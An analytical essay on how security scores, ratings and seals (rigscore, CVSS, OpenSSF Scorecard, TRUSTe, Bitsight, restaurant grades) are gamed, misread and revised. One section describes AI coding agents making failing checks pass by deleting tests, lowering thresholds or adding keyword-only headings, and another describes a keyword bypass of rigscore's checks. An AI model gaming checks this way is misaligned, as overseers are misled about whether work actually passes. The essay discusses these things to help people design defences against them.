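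The law also imposes a penalty of at least $13,946, at the 2024 rate, for each false claim. A contractor in LOGZONE's position that billed monthly for the 47 months the allegations cover would face minimum penalties of about $655,000. Together with triple damages, these would make lying unprofitable if the chance of detection were above 18 per cent. But LOGZONE paid exactly double the restitution, so it apparently paid no such penalties. Triple damages and penalties do little to deter a contractor who expects the government to give them up in a settlement.

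Nobody knows p, the chance that a false score is caught, because nobody knows how many the government has missed. ComplexDiscovery counts nine cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act in the 2025 fiscal year, worth more than $52 million, and some had nothing to do with scores. If 1,000 contractors have reported false scores and the government catches nine a year for five years, each has a 4.5 per cent chance of getting caught. At double restitution, the expected penalty is nine cents for each dollar gained, and the penalty F would have to be more than 22 times the gain to deter anyone.

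This calculation leaves out conscience, and it leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and damage to a company's reputation, which all add to F. Still, in its complaint against Georgia Tech, the government alleged that the risk of a false-claims case had not deterred the university. The $875,000 the university paid was small for an organisation whose research corporation signed more than $423 million in government contracts in 2022.

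It may be easier to raise p than F. The Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Whistleblowers brought the MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and Honeywell cases, and their shares ranged from 18 to 23 per cent. The two Georgia Tech whistleblowers had worked on the university's cybersecurity team, so they were well placed to know what the score left out. The Act also treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by deliberately not finding out its true score.

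Random audits would be another way to deter false scores. If every audit exposes a false score, the department has to audit more than half of all contractors when the penalty is double damages, but only a tenth when offenders pay ten times their gain. Small companies often could not pay that much, and assessors' mistakes would ruin some honest ones. Compulsory assessment of every contractor would make such penalties unnecessary, but honest companies would bear much of the cost.

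### Meeting the letter of a check

A project can raise its score without falsifying the result if a check is easy to satisfy. Two of rigscore's checks, worth 24 of its 100 points, use keyword matching to see whether CLAUDE.md covers certain ideas, such as path restrictions, which limit the folders an AI assistant may use. headlessmode warns that a file passes if it has a heading about path restrictions followed by a sentence that makes every path available. A project with 66 points from the other eleven checks and none from these two could go from a C to an A if such text earned full marks.

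A template security policy pasted in for the points at least states a procedure that somebody might later follow, whereas the text here contradicts its own heading. Even a sincere rule would not block the assistant from opening a file, because CLAUDE.md contains only instructions, which a model may ignore. The keyword is a proxy for the rule, which is itself a proxy for what the assistant can access.

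headlessmode keeps a list of known ways to fool these checks as a test file in the tool's public code. Anyone who reads it learns which 24 points to treat with suspicion. A programmer who tries to improve the checks can use the same examples to find out which tricks still work. Publishing the list also makes it awkward for headlessmode to present the score later as something stronger.

Publishing how a test works shows people how to cheat it. For rigscore this seems to do little harm, because the code is public and a keyword search is easy to recognise, so someone who wanted to fool it would probably have needed only a few minutes to work out how. Publication does more harm to a test that depends on surprise. If an assessor plans to send staff a fake phishing email, publishing the date and wording beforehand would make the result worthless.

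The effect of gaming the score also depends on who uses it. A developer who runs rigscore on a private project and games it deceives nobody else. If an employer blocks any project that scores below 70, every developer in the company can use the same list to get past the gate. The employer could reasonably ignore the two keyword checks in its gate, but only because headlessmode has revealed the weakness.

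People who find flaws in software often tell its maker first and publish the details once a fix is ready. The same practice would suit a weak check that its publisher can repair in a few weeks. It works less well for keyword matching, which will always miss some ways of reversing a rule's meaning, so a complete fix might never come. Keeping quiet would then mostly protect the score's reputation while harming the people who rely on it.

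A language model reading the whole passage would probably catch the crude reversal, but its verdict might change from one run to the next, and a determined cheat could write text designed to sway that verdict. A more reliable check would start the assistant, ask it to open a harmless file outside the permitted folder and see whether it succeeds. rigscore only reads configuration files, so it is quick and safe to use but cannot run this test.

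### Improving only what the test examines

Real improvements can also be limited to what the test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, introduced a crash test in which a car's front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened them.

In 2016 the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had its top rating, "good", for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have rated good. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. In some of the vehicles, engineers could see reinforcement on the driver's side that was missing on the passenger side. The IIHS later added a passenger-side rating and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award.

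Manufacturers had good reason to protect the driver first, so it would be harsh to call all of this cheating. Every car on the road has a driver, many have no front passenger, and the IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that would get improvements into more cars quickly. Drivers were better protected in the type of crash tested. But a buyer who took "good" to cover both front seats was wrong, and the manufacturers had little commercial reason to correct the mistake.

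A security team that knows which systems an assessor will examine can secure only those. A company might have 100 servers and secure only the 20 it plans to show. If the assessor picks five at random instead, the chance that all five are secured is about one in 4,900. Random selection is less effective against smaller omissions. If the company has secured 80 of the 100, all five will be secured about a third of the time. The assessor can reduce that chance by examining more servers, but this won't reveal a weakness that isn't on a server, such as an untrained help desk.

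### Lenient graders

In the cases so far, the scored party manipulated the score. Graders may do so as well, even when they work for the public. New York City inspectors give restaurants points for hygiene violations, so a low score is good. Since 2010, a score of 13 or less has earned an A, and 14 to 27 a B. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of restaurant grading in several American jurisdictions, Daniel Ho found that New York's scores clustered just inside the A range.

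Restaurants presumably try harder when an A is within reach, but they can't easily control their exact totals because they don't know what an inspector will notice. Inspectors have more control because they decide whether to record a minor fault and, for many violations, how serious it is. They also know that a B will upset the owner, may lead to a dispute and brings a further inspection. An inspector who has counted 14 points can avoid all that by overlooking one minor fault.

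One point makes almost no difference to hygiene, so the leniency does little harm in any one kitchen. It does more harm by making the grades less informative to customers, since restaurants that deserved a B now get the same A as much cleaner ones. Ho also found that a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its score at the next inspection, and that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. A published grade with a sharp cut-off seems to put pressure on both the graders and the businesses being graded.

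The pressure is likely to be stronger when the scored party chooses and pays the grader, as contractors do under CMMC. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. An outside assessment can therefore improve what is being measured if the assessor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

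It is much less clear whether restaurant grades improve health. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grade cards in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and concluded that the cards had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. For years this was among the best evidence that publishing a score could improve what it measured.

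Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the cards appeared. The end of such an outbreak can make the cards look effective when they are not. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125 a month and then ends, admissions fall by 20 per cent even if restaurants are no cleaner. They also found the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants.

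That comparison makes it hard to keep crediting the cards with the 20 per cent. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, and any effect on illness could be too small to see in hospital records. But the rise in inspection scores after 1998 can't show that kitchens became cleaner, because more lenient inspectors would also have raised scores.

### AI agents told to make a check pass

Developers now give much of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands. An agent told to make a failing check pass can fix the fault, but it may also be able to delete the test, lower the threshold or add the heading that the check looks for. It can do this far faster than a person, and it can read a list of known bypasses in a public repository as easily as any other file.

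Suppose one model cheats on 1 per cent of the failing checks it is asked to repair and another cheats on 63 per cent. If a team had each model repair 200 failing checks, it would get about two fraudulent passes from the first and about 126 from the second. A pass would therefore deserve much less trust if it came from the second model.

The team could estimate such rates by running each model through test scenarios, but the results might not hold in ordinary work, because the scenarios have to offer an opportunity to cheat and many everyday tasks don't. A different set of scenarios could also change the ranking of the models.

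A team can prevent some gaming by storing its tests and thresholds where the agent has no permission to change them. The agent then couldn't delete a test, but it could still put an empty heading in CLAUDE.md, which it may legitimately need to edit. To catch the empty heading, the team would need a check that tries to open a forbidden file and passes only if the attempt fails.

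## How an honest score is misread as a certificate

A score can mislead even when nobody has gamed it, because readers often think it guarantees more than the checks support. Publishers usually warn against this, but they differ in which misreadings they warn about.

### Configuration read as resistance to attack

headlessmode tells users that rigscore measures "configuration hygiene, not runtime security". The tool reads files on a developer's disk. It does not watch the AI assistant at work, and it does not check the descriptions that a running tool server sends the assistant to explain what each tool does. If an attacker rewrote those descriptions to mislead the assistant, every file on the disk could stay the same, and so could the score.

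Secure Score rates how far an organisation has adopted recommended protections in Microsoft 365, a package of email, document and other office services. Microsoft warns that the score is not "an absolute measurement of how likely breaches can occur" and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

headlessmode's warning is the more useful one, because it tells readers what the tool did not look at, so they can examine it some other way. Microsoft's warning rules out the reading that an organisation is secure, but the word "absolute" leaves room for the idea that a higher score means a lower chance of a breach. Microsoft also invites organisations to compare their scores with those of similar organisations and to use them as performance indicators, which makes that idea more tempting. It would need evidence about outcomes.

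In one of Microsoft's examples, an organisation earns 10 points if all its users log in with a second proof of identity, and 5 points if 50 out of 100 do. At 90 out of 100, it would earn 9 points. But if an attacker had stolen the passwords of five randomly chosen users, there would be a 42 per cent chance that at least one of them had no second proof. The score of 9 correctly measures adoption, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the organisation is nine-tenths protected.

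### The axios compromise

axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests to web servers, with about 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the lead maintainer's account of how this happened. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, and then to a video meeting that several other people seemed to be attending. A message in the meeting claimed that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, which was malware that gave the attacker access to the computer and to the maintainer's npm account.

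getcommit.dev, which offers a different kind of package score, describes axios as "attacked despite a strong Scorecard" and gives its score as 8.0. That figure has no date, and it comes from a post written after the attack. ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects, has a dated result from before the attack, and it is only 5.7. It comes from 11 August 2025, more than seven months earlier, so the score may have changed by March. After the attack, DepScope showed 6.7 on a page updated on 21 April, and SafeDep's *axios@1.15.0* shows 6.9 for a later release. The case is therefore a poor example of a project with a high Scorecard result that was compromised anyway.

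The axios case is a better example for another score, Snyk's "package health". A few months before the attack, Snyk's *axios* gave the library 89 out of 100 and listed no known security issues. Scorecard had counted 44 known vulnerabilities in August. Both results may have been right, since Snyk considers only the other packages axios needs to run, and many of the 44 vulnerabilities were probably in tools its developers use.

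Neither number had much to do with the attack. None of the 15 checks in the August result examines who can publish axios on npm or how well those people protect their computers, so the attacker could have done the same to a project with a perfect 10.

A more relevant check might also have missed the problem. According to Datadog Security Labs, the last legitimate version before the attack came through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a project's automated build. The attacker bypassed the build and published directly from the stolen account, which npm still allowed. A check for trusted publishing in that last legitimate version would have awarded the points.

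getcommit.dev flags any package with more than 10 million weekly downloads and only one npm account able to publish it, a rule that covers axios and at least six other packages. This comes nearer to what went wrong, but the obvious remedy could make things worse. If the project gave a second person full publishing rights, an attacker would have two people to deceive and would need to succeed with only one. Requiring two people to approve each release would help, and a count of accounts can't distinguish between these arrangements.

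### Severity read as risk

People can misread scores for individual software flaws in a similar way. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, maintains the system. The number most people see is the base score, which covers characteristics of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much damage that could do. It leaves out how many people use the affected feature, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and what a particular organisation would lose.

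FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score as a measure of severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Users can add information about current threats and their own systems, but if they leave this out, the calculator fills in default values and still produces a complete score.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 servers and two flaws to fix. One flaw has a base score of 9.8 but affects a feature that only two servers use, both cut off from the internet. The other scores 6.5, but it affects all 1,000 servers and criminals are already exploiting it. If the company's rule is to fix flaws scoring above 7 first, its staff will start with the two isolated servers.

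Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that runs in more than twenty billion installations. In *CVSS is dead to us*, he explains why the project refuses to supply CVSS scores. The calculator has no input for whether a flaw affects few users or only an unusual platform, so it tends to give high scores to anything that uses a network. The curl team instead rates each flaw low, medium, high or critical, based on its knowledge of the code and how people use it.

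Although curl refuses to score its flaws, the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds scores to the public record. At the end of 2024, CISA gave a 9.1, "critical", to a flaw that the curl team had rated low. Stenberg asked for a 5.3, the score he had managed to get from the calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed the score to 3.4 without explanation. Some companies are required by contract to deal with high-scoring flaws within a set number of days, so the difference between 9.1 and 3.4 could determine whether they had to act urgently or not at all.

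Defenders of CVSS reply that the base score is only a starting point. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding information about threats and local systems to turn a worst-case figure into an estimate of risk. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* notes that some of the criticism concerns how organisations use the system. One commenter on Stenberg's post blamed CISA's scoring rather than CVSS itself. Another said companies are supposed to rescore each flaw for their own systems, but often lack the trained staff to do it. A participant in the group that maintains CVSS agreed that a single assessment can hardly suit every platform, and said the group was discussing guidance for scoring each platform separately.

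The defenders are right about what the system was designed for, but their reply is a weaker defense of the score as most people receive it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) doesn't assess threats or local conditions, so anyone who copies a score from it gets the part that FIRST says is not enough. Local information would not have prevented the curl episode either, since 9.1 and 3.4 were presumably both base scores. One commenter suggested that Stenberg should have filled in the environmental part, but that part is for each user to complete, and curl's developers can't know the circumstances of twenty billion installations.

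curl's own ratings have the same limitation. A flaw that the team rates low because it requires rare circumstances may be serious for a company where those circumstances hold. The team's advantage is that it understands the code, so it is less likely to be wrong about the flaw itself.

A missing score can also mislead. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, used to add its own severity score to every flaw, but it stopped doing this routinely in April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST now marks flaws outside its priority categories as "Not Scheduled" and doesn't score them automatically, and that the agency concedes its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. A company whose scanner treats a missing score as zero would get no alert about such a flaw.

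### Grades and thresholds

Turning a score into a grade adds another source of error. In rigscore, a 74 is a C and any score from 75 to 89 is a B. A single warning about a tool server lowers the score by about two points, which can be enough to move a project from "Good foundation, some gaps" to "Moderate risk, needs attention". Another project could drop from 89 to 75 and keep its grade.

*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) sets an unusually strict top grade. Its tool, SkillTester, rates skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to AI agents. The security score is the average of a skill's pass rates in three groups of tests, which cover abnormal behaviour, permissions and sensitive data. A skill gets "Pass" only if it scores 100, "Caution" if it scores at least 80 but less than 100, and "Risky" if it scores below 80.

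"Pass" therefore means that the skill passed every test, while "Caution" covers a wide range of results. If each group had 20 tests, a skill that failed one test would score 98.3, and a skill that failed half the tests on sensitive data and no others would score 83.3. Both would be labeled "Caution". The tests also have equal weight within a group, so leaking a live password could lower a skill's score no more than keeping a careless log.

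The strict rule can also give safe skills a "Caution". If each of 60 tests had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing a safe skill, 45 per cent of safe skills would get that label, and users might learn to ignore it. A "Pass" would not prove that a skill is safe either. If the tests were like independent random requests, a skill that misbehaved on 2 per cent of requests would still have about a 30 per cent chance of passing all 60. Wang and colleagues state that exhaustive certification is outside the tool's scope, but a user who sees only the word "Pass" may not know that.

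A bad grade can be just as misleading. Anyone who looked up the F that rigscore gives its own code would conclude that it has critical issues, but the grade mainly reflects low coverage, because rigscore is an npm package with no container settings or tool servers to examine. When the tool scales a score down for low coverage, the result is the number of points earned, so its 35 means 35 points out of fewer than 50 available, or more than 70 per cent. Without the scaling, it would have received at least a C.

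Even a flawless package in the same position could not reach 50, and the default gate is 70. Its developers could get it through only by adding something for the tool to examine, such as a container they didn't need, however carefully they worked.

headlessmode's lower gate of 30 for rigscore's own builds is sensible for detecting a decline, because it compares the project with its own past. It is a loose test, though: a critical finding in a check worth 4 points would leave a score of 31, and the build would go ahead. Passing a gate at 30 means only that rigscore has not become much worse, whereas a company that sets a gate at 70 for outside software probably wants to know whether the software is good enough to use.

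### Seals and who applies for them

A seal reduces the result to a single image, and it can lose its meaning depending on who chooses to apply for it. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites in the 2000s. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared TRUSTe's customers with other popular sites, about half a million sites in all. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs they offered to check for spyware.

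| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

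Edelman explains this by adverse selection. Buyers can't tell which sellers are honest, and dishonest sellers have the most to gain from looking honest. A famous shop hardly needs a seal, but an unknown site with an unpleasant business model may find it worth the fee. If the certifier mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves, such sites can get the seal as easily as any other and will apply more often. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, but in Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones.

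Edelman suggests that many visitors are slow to notice when untrustworthy sites carry a seal, so later members benefit from the reputation of good early ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its roughly 1,550 members in January 2006 were. These figures are based on the assumption that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

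TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts that a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe's objection about privacy is a fair defence of the certified privacy policies, which SiteAdvisor did not test. But it does not help a visitor who took the seal as a sign that a site was safe to deal with, and Edelman's figures are evidence against that reading.

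A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more thoroughly. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without the seal. The difference is not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or forms, those with the seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than those without it, so the evidence that the stricter seal worked is weak. Its thoroughness also limited its growth, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

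Even an accurate seal goes out of date. TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Visitors saw the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had repeated the review.

Security seals rest on more technical evidence, since the company selling the seal regularly scans the website for flaws. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten seal providers. They built an online shop with 12 deliberate flaws and got eight of the providers to scan it. The best found 5 of the 11 flaws it was supposed to look for, and two found none.

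The team also asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. In one working day per site, the researchers found severe flaws in seven, and in three of four online shops they could order goods at any price they chose. They found a flaw in one shop before testing began, when the apostrophe in "don't" in their message to it caused a database error. These results refute the claim that a sealed site is secure, though nine volunteers are too few to estimate how common such flaws are.

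Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed sites of similar popularity and type to find out whether the sealed ones were at least better. They looked for nine visible signs of good or bad practice, such as protection against forged form submissions. Only three differed significantly, and two of those favoured the unsealed sites. Unlike Edelman's privacy seals, these seals were not associated with clearly worse sites, but a visitor could learn almost nothing from them about a site's security.

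When a site fails its scan and does not fix the problem within a few days, most providers make the seal invisible. To a visitor, the site then looks like one that never bought a seal. But an attacker who checks the seals every day can see which ones have vanished and use that to choose targets. Over two months, the seals of 333 sites disappeared or reappeared.

### A label for the axios score

Many of these misreadings would be harder to make if a score came with a short label. The example below uses the axios result from August 2025.

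| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 5.7 out of 10 |
| What was checked | The public source code repository, at commit 2a97634 |
| When | 11 August 2025 |
| By whom | Automatic scan with OpenSSF's Scorecard; operator not recorded |
| Version | v5.2.1-40-gf6ed084d, a development build |
| Coverage | 12 of 15 checks, with 78 per cent of the weight |
| No result | Packaging, branch protection, signed releases |
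| Range if those checks had given results | 4.4 to 6.6 |
| What it does not show | Who can publish axios on npm, how safe their computers are, or whether the published package matches the source code |

The range comes from recalculating the average with the three missing checks scored first as zeros and then as tens. It shows how much the missing results could change the score, which the coverage figure alone does not. It also shows that they can't account for the 8.0 on getcommit.dev, so either the project or the tool must have changed between the two scans.

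The reasons for the gaps are worth including in the full report. The scan lacked access to the branch protection settings. It also found no automated process for publishing packages, although another check in the same scan had read a file called publish.yml. A reader who took "no result" to mean that no such process existed would probably have been wrong.

The label should also have an expiry date. One of Scorecard's checks counts a project's activity over the previous 90 days, and 90 days would be a reasonable limit for the whole result. The 5.7 was 232 days old on the day of the attack.

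The full label is too long for a badge on a project's front page, but "5.7, source code only, 78% covered, August 2025" would fit. The badge could link to the full label for anyone deciding whether to depend on the library.

The last row of the label is the one a buyer can act on. A company that knows the score does not cover publishing rights could wait a day before installing any new release. npm removed the two malicious versions of axios about three hours after the first appeared, so the delay would have kept both out.

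## Fixing the weights in advance, and when to change them

Publishers revise their formulas, some every year, so a system can get a new score although nothing in it has changed. To limit this, a publisher can freeze the weights, which means fixing and announcing them before it scores any system and changing them only in a new, numbered version of the score.

### What a freeze has to cover

Fixing the weights is not enough if the components can still change. On 16 July 2026, Bitsight replaced a component of its company ratings that covered how quickly companies patch known flaws, and gave the new component the same 20 per cent weight. Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang (2026) explain in *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* that the old component depended mainly on how long a flaw stayed open, whereas the new one limits the effect of minor flaws. A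 company that patches serious flaws within days and leaves minor ones for a year could therefore gain from the change.

A freeze therefore has to include the checks and the rules for passing them. It must also include the grade thresholds, because lowering the minimum score for a B from 75 to 74 turns some Cs into Bs without changing any scores.

Outside data are harder to fix in advance than weights. Bitsight's new component uses CVSS severity scores, and Silberstein, in *The 2026 Ratings Algorithm Update*, says later changes to those scores will apply automatically. A correction like the one that lowered a curl flaw's score from 9.1 to 3.4 could then change a company's rating. Freezing the data too would be worse, since a list of known flaws is out of date within days. It makes more sense to fix which list the tool reads and how it reads it, and to record the date of each reading.

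Some scores also depend on how other companies perform. SecurityScorecard, a competitor of Bitsight, scores each company partly by comparing it with others of similar size and internet presence. It regroups these peers whenever it recalibrates its formula, and recounts how common each problem is among them (SecurityScorecard, 2026). A company can then lose points because its peers have fixed a problem that it has not, even if the problem carries the same weight as before.

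The publisher also has to say how long the freeze lasts and who can end it. headlessmode keeps rigscore's weights in one file of its public code and advises users to pin their automated builds to a released version where one is available. Pinning lets users freeze the formula without any promise from the publisher. But the sample build settings on the page that gives this advice fetch the newest code, so anyone who copies them has a build check that can change whenever a developer edits the weights.

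### What it prevents

A publisher that can adjust the weights after seeing the results may keep adjusting them until a famous project gets an A, or until the score seems to predict incidents. Suppose it tries 20 sets of weights, none of which has any real relation to incidents. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5 per cent level would be 64 per cent. Different weights on the same checks give similar totals, so the true chance would be lower, but still more than the 5 per cent the publisher would report.

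Medical researchers have the same problem when they can choose which outcome to report after a trial ends. To prevent this, they pre-register trials, publishing the main outcome and often the planned analysis before the results are in. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become the rule. The fall is steep, though other things also changed in those years.

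Freezing a score's weights makes it possible to test the score fairly on later breaches. A good fit to earlier breaches proves little, because the publisher has usually seen them, along with old scores, when it chooses the weights. SecurityScorecard reports that under the formula it adopted in April 2024, companies graded F were 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those graded A, up from 7.7 times under the old formula. The company had studied more than 15,000 breaches to set its risk levels. Breaches since April 2024 would show how much of the improvement was real if the weights had stayed the same, but they have changed.

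The comparison with medicine is limited because companies study published weights to look more secure, and patients do nothing similar with a trial's registration.

Freezing the weights also makes it harder for a publisher to give way to the companies it scores. SecurityScorecard's customers can say whether a problem deducts too many points, too few or about the right number, and the company considers their answers when it recalibrates. Customers can do this only on their own scorecard, not on a supplier's, so everyone who comments on a penalty is commenting on their own score. Rated companies know things that a publisher cannot see from outside, and some of their complaints will be right. With frozen weights, the publisher can collect complaints for a year and then settle them together, with published reasons, instead of conceding one at a time to whoever complains most.

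The other danger is that a score can improve only because the formula changed. SecurityScorecard's history page shows scores from the old formula up to April 2024 and from the new one afterwards, so a director reading the chart could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the company's security. Trend Micro (2026) warned its customers that any shift in their risk index at the time of its June update was "not a change in your actual security posture". The warning is helpful but too sweeping, because some customers must have fixed or broken something in the same week. They could separate the two effects only by calculating the index with both the old and new formulas.

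### One project under two sets of weights

rigscore shows how large the effect can be. Take a project that gets nothing for its tool servers or its skill files and full marks on every other check. The table scores it with the weights that headlessmode published for version 0.3.0 and with those of version 2.0.0, using the current grade bands for both.

| | v0.3.0 | v2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost on tool servers | 18 | 14 |
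| Points lost on skill files | 12 | 10 |
| Points from the seven other checks in both versions | 70 | 52 |
| Points from four checks not in v0.3.0 | – | 24 |
| Score | 70 | 76 |
| Grade | C | B |

Nobody has touched the project, yet a company with a gate at 75 would have blocked it before and would now let it through.

The whole rise in the project's score comes from the four added checks, all of which the project passes. Headlessmode also cut the weight of the two failed checks from 30 points to 24, but this does not explain the rise. Among the nine checks that both versions share, the failed pair's share of the weight grew from 30 per cent to nearly 32. On those nine alone, the score would have slipped from 70 to 68. If there had been nothing for the four added checks to examine, the tool would have left them out and the project would still have a C.

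Suppose the developer repairs the skill files at about the time of the upgrade, and the project's reported score rises 16 points, from 70 to 86. Measured with the new weights, the repair accounts for 10 of those points and the change of formula for 6. Measured with the old weights, the repair accounts for 12 and the change of formula for 4. Neither split is more correct, but under both it would be wrong for a manager to credit the developer with all 16 points.

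Adding six points also doesn't reliably convert an old score into a new one. A project that passed all nine of the old checks but fails the new ones on Claude's settings and stored credentials would drop from 100 to 86. Comparing such projects requires running the new version on the old files. This is possible for code, since a repository keeps its history, but a rating firm cannot scan the internet as it was last year.

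### What it costs

Fixed weights go out of date as threats change. SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, grades how well websites encrypt their connections. Its 2009 rating guide gave numerical scores in several categories. By 2013 the guide no longer fitted the threats, and a full revision would have taken months. *SSL Labs update increases security requirements* (Ristic, 2013) describes a stopgap in which the service kept the original text, added rules that gave an F for some faults and capped the grade at B for others, and stopped showing the score out of 100. Qualys' *SSL Labs Grading Redesign (Preview 1)* (2017) called the numerical system "largely obsolete", although it was still at the core of the grading.

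A freeze is harder to maintain in an emergency. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, that let attackers run their own code on a great many servers. A score could not reasonably have ignored it until the next annual version. SecurityScorecard normally gives at least 30 days' notice of changes but allows itself to move faster for acute threats, citing Log4j as an example. Such an exception is reasonable as long as the publisher gives the amended formula its own version number and defines an emergency beforehand, so that it can't treat any awkward result as one.

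A fixed target is also easier to learn. If a team spends 40 hours finding a loophole that saves it 10 hours of real work at every monthly scan, it recovers that time after four months and is 80 hours ahead after a year. If the publisher closes the loophole after three months, the team loses 10 hours. However, new weights rarely close a loophole. The publisher has to change the check, and honest teams also have to learn the new rules.

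Finally, mistakes can persist between yearly updates. Until July 2026, Bitsight gave organisations with no internet domain from which to send email an F for one email safeguard and a C for another. The harm was small because each safeguard had a weight of only 1 per cent, but a mistake noticed in August, after a July update, stays for eleven months.

When a tool departs from its own published rules, the publisher can fix the bug at any time. Changing a weight between versions because somebody has come to think it is wrong is riskier. Qualys' *SSL Labs Grading Changes January 2017* (2017) describes one change as correcting "a flaw in the grading criteria" that had treated weak encryption too leniently. Qualys was surely right about the encryption, but a publisher could describe nearly any change of mind in those words, so corrections of this kind are better left for the next version.

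### How publishers change their scores

Publishers differ a good deal in how much warning they give and how easily users can compare the old and new results.

| Score | Change | Notice | Means of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityScorecard | New levels for four kinds of problem, May 2026 | Normally 30 days or more | Projected score, shown beforehand |
| Bitsight | One component replaced and one added, July 2026 | Three months | Preview rating |
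| SSL Labs | Cap of B for old protocols, January 2020 | 14 months | Warning in the results from October 2019 |
| CVSS | Version 4.0, November 2023 | At least 11 weeks | Version number in each score's record |

SecurityScorecard gave reasons for each of its changes in May 2026. It raised the penalty for two signs that a company's machines may be attacking others, and lowered it for two website faults that it had treated as too serious. The first sign is an address caught trying to exploit a known flaw. Companies in the top third for these findings were 3.0 times as likely to suffer a breach as those in the bottom third. The second sign concerns machines that relay anonymous traffic, and companies in the top quarter for these findings were 2.0 times as likely to suffer a breach as those in the bottom quarter. The two figures can't be compared directly because the groups differ, but customers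 can still see what kind of evidence SecurityScorecard used and dispute it.

The company says its algorithm changes every three to four years, but it recalibrates the weights much more often. SecurityScorecard (2025) announced a recalibration in October 2025, seven months before the one in May 2026. The algorithm's name therefore isn't enough to identify the weights behind a score, and a contract that requires a certain score should also give the recalibration date.

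Bitsight's change was smaller. Conry (2026), in *Ratings Algorithm Update (RAU26)*, reports a new weight of 1 per cent for DMARC, a safeguard against forged email that customers could already see but that had carried no weight, and a cut from 27 to 26 per cent for signs of compromised machines. Before the launch, Silberstein wrote that the new patching component would bring a "modest improvement" in how well the overall rating tracks real incidents. Al Rashid and colleagues then compared the old and new ratings with records of breaches and ransomware attacks, and found similar correlations with overlapping margins of error. So Bitsight has no clear evidence that the new formula predicts breaches better. The formula may still be fairer, especially to organisations without domains, but it creates a break in the series for those that track their ratings from year to year. Bitsight (2026) lists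 stability among its principles because real security changes slowly, and admits that the principles are difficult to balance.

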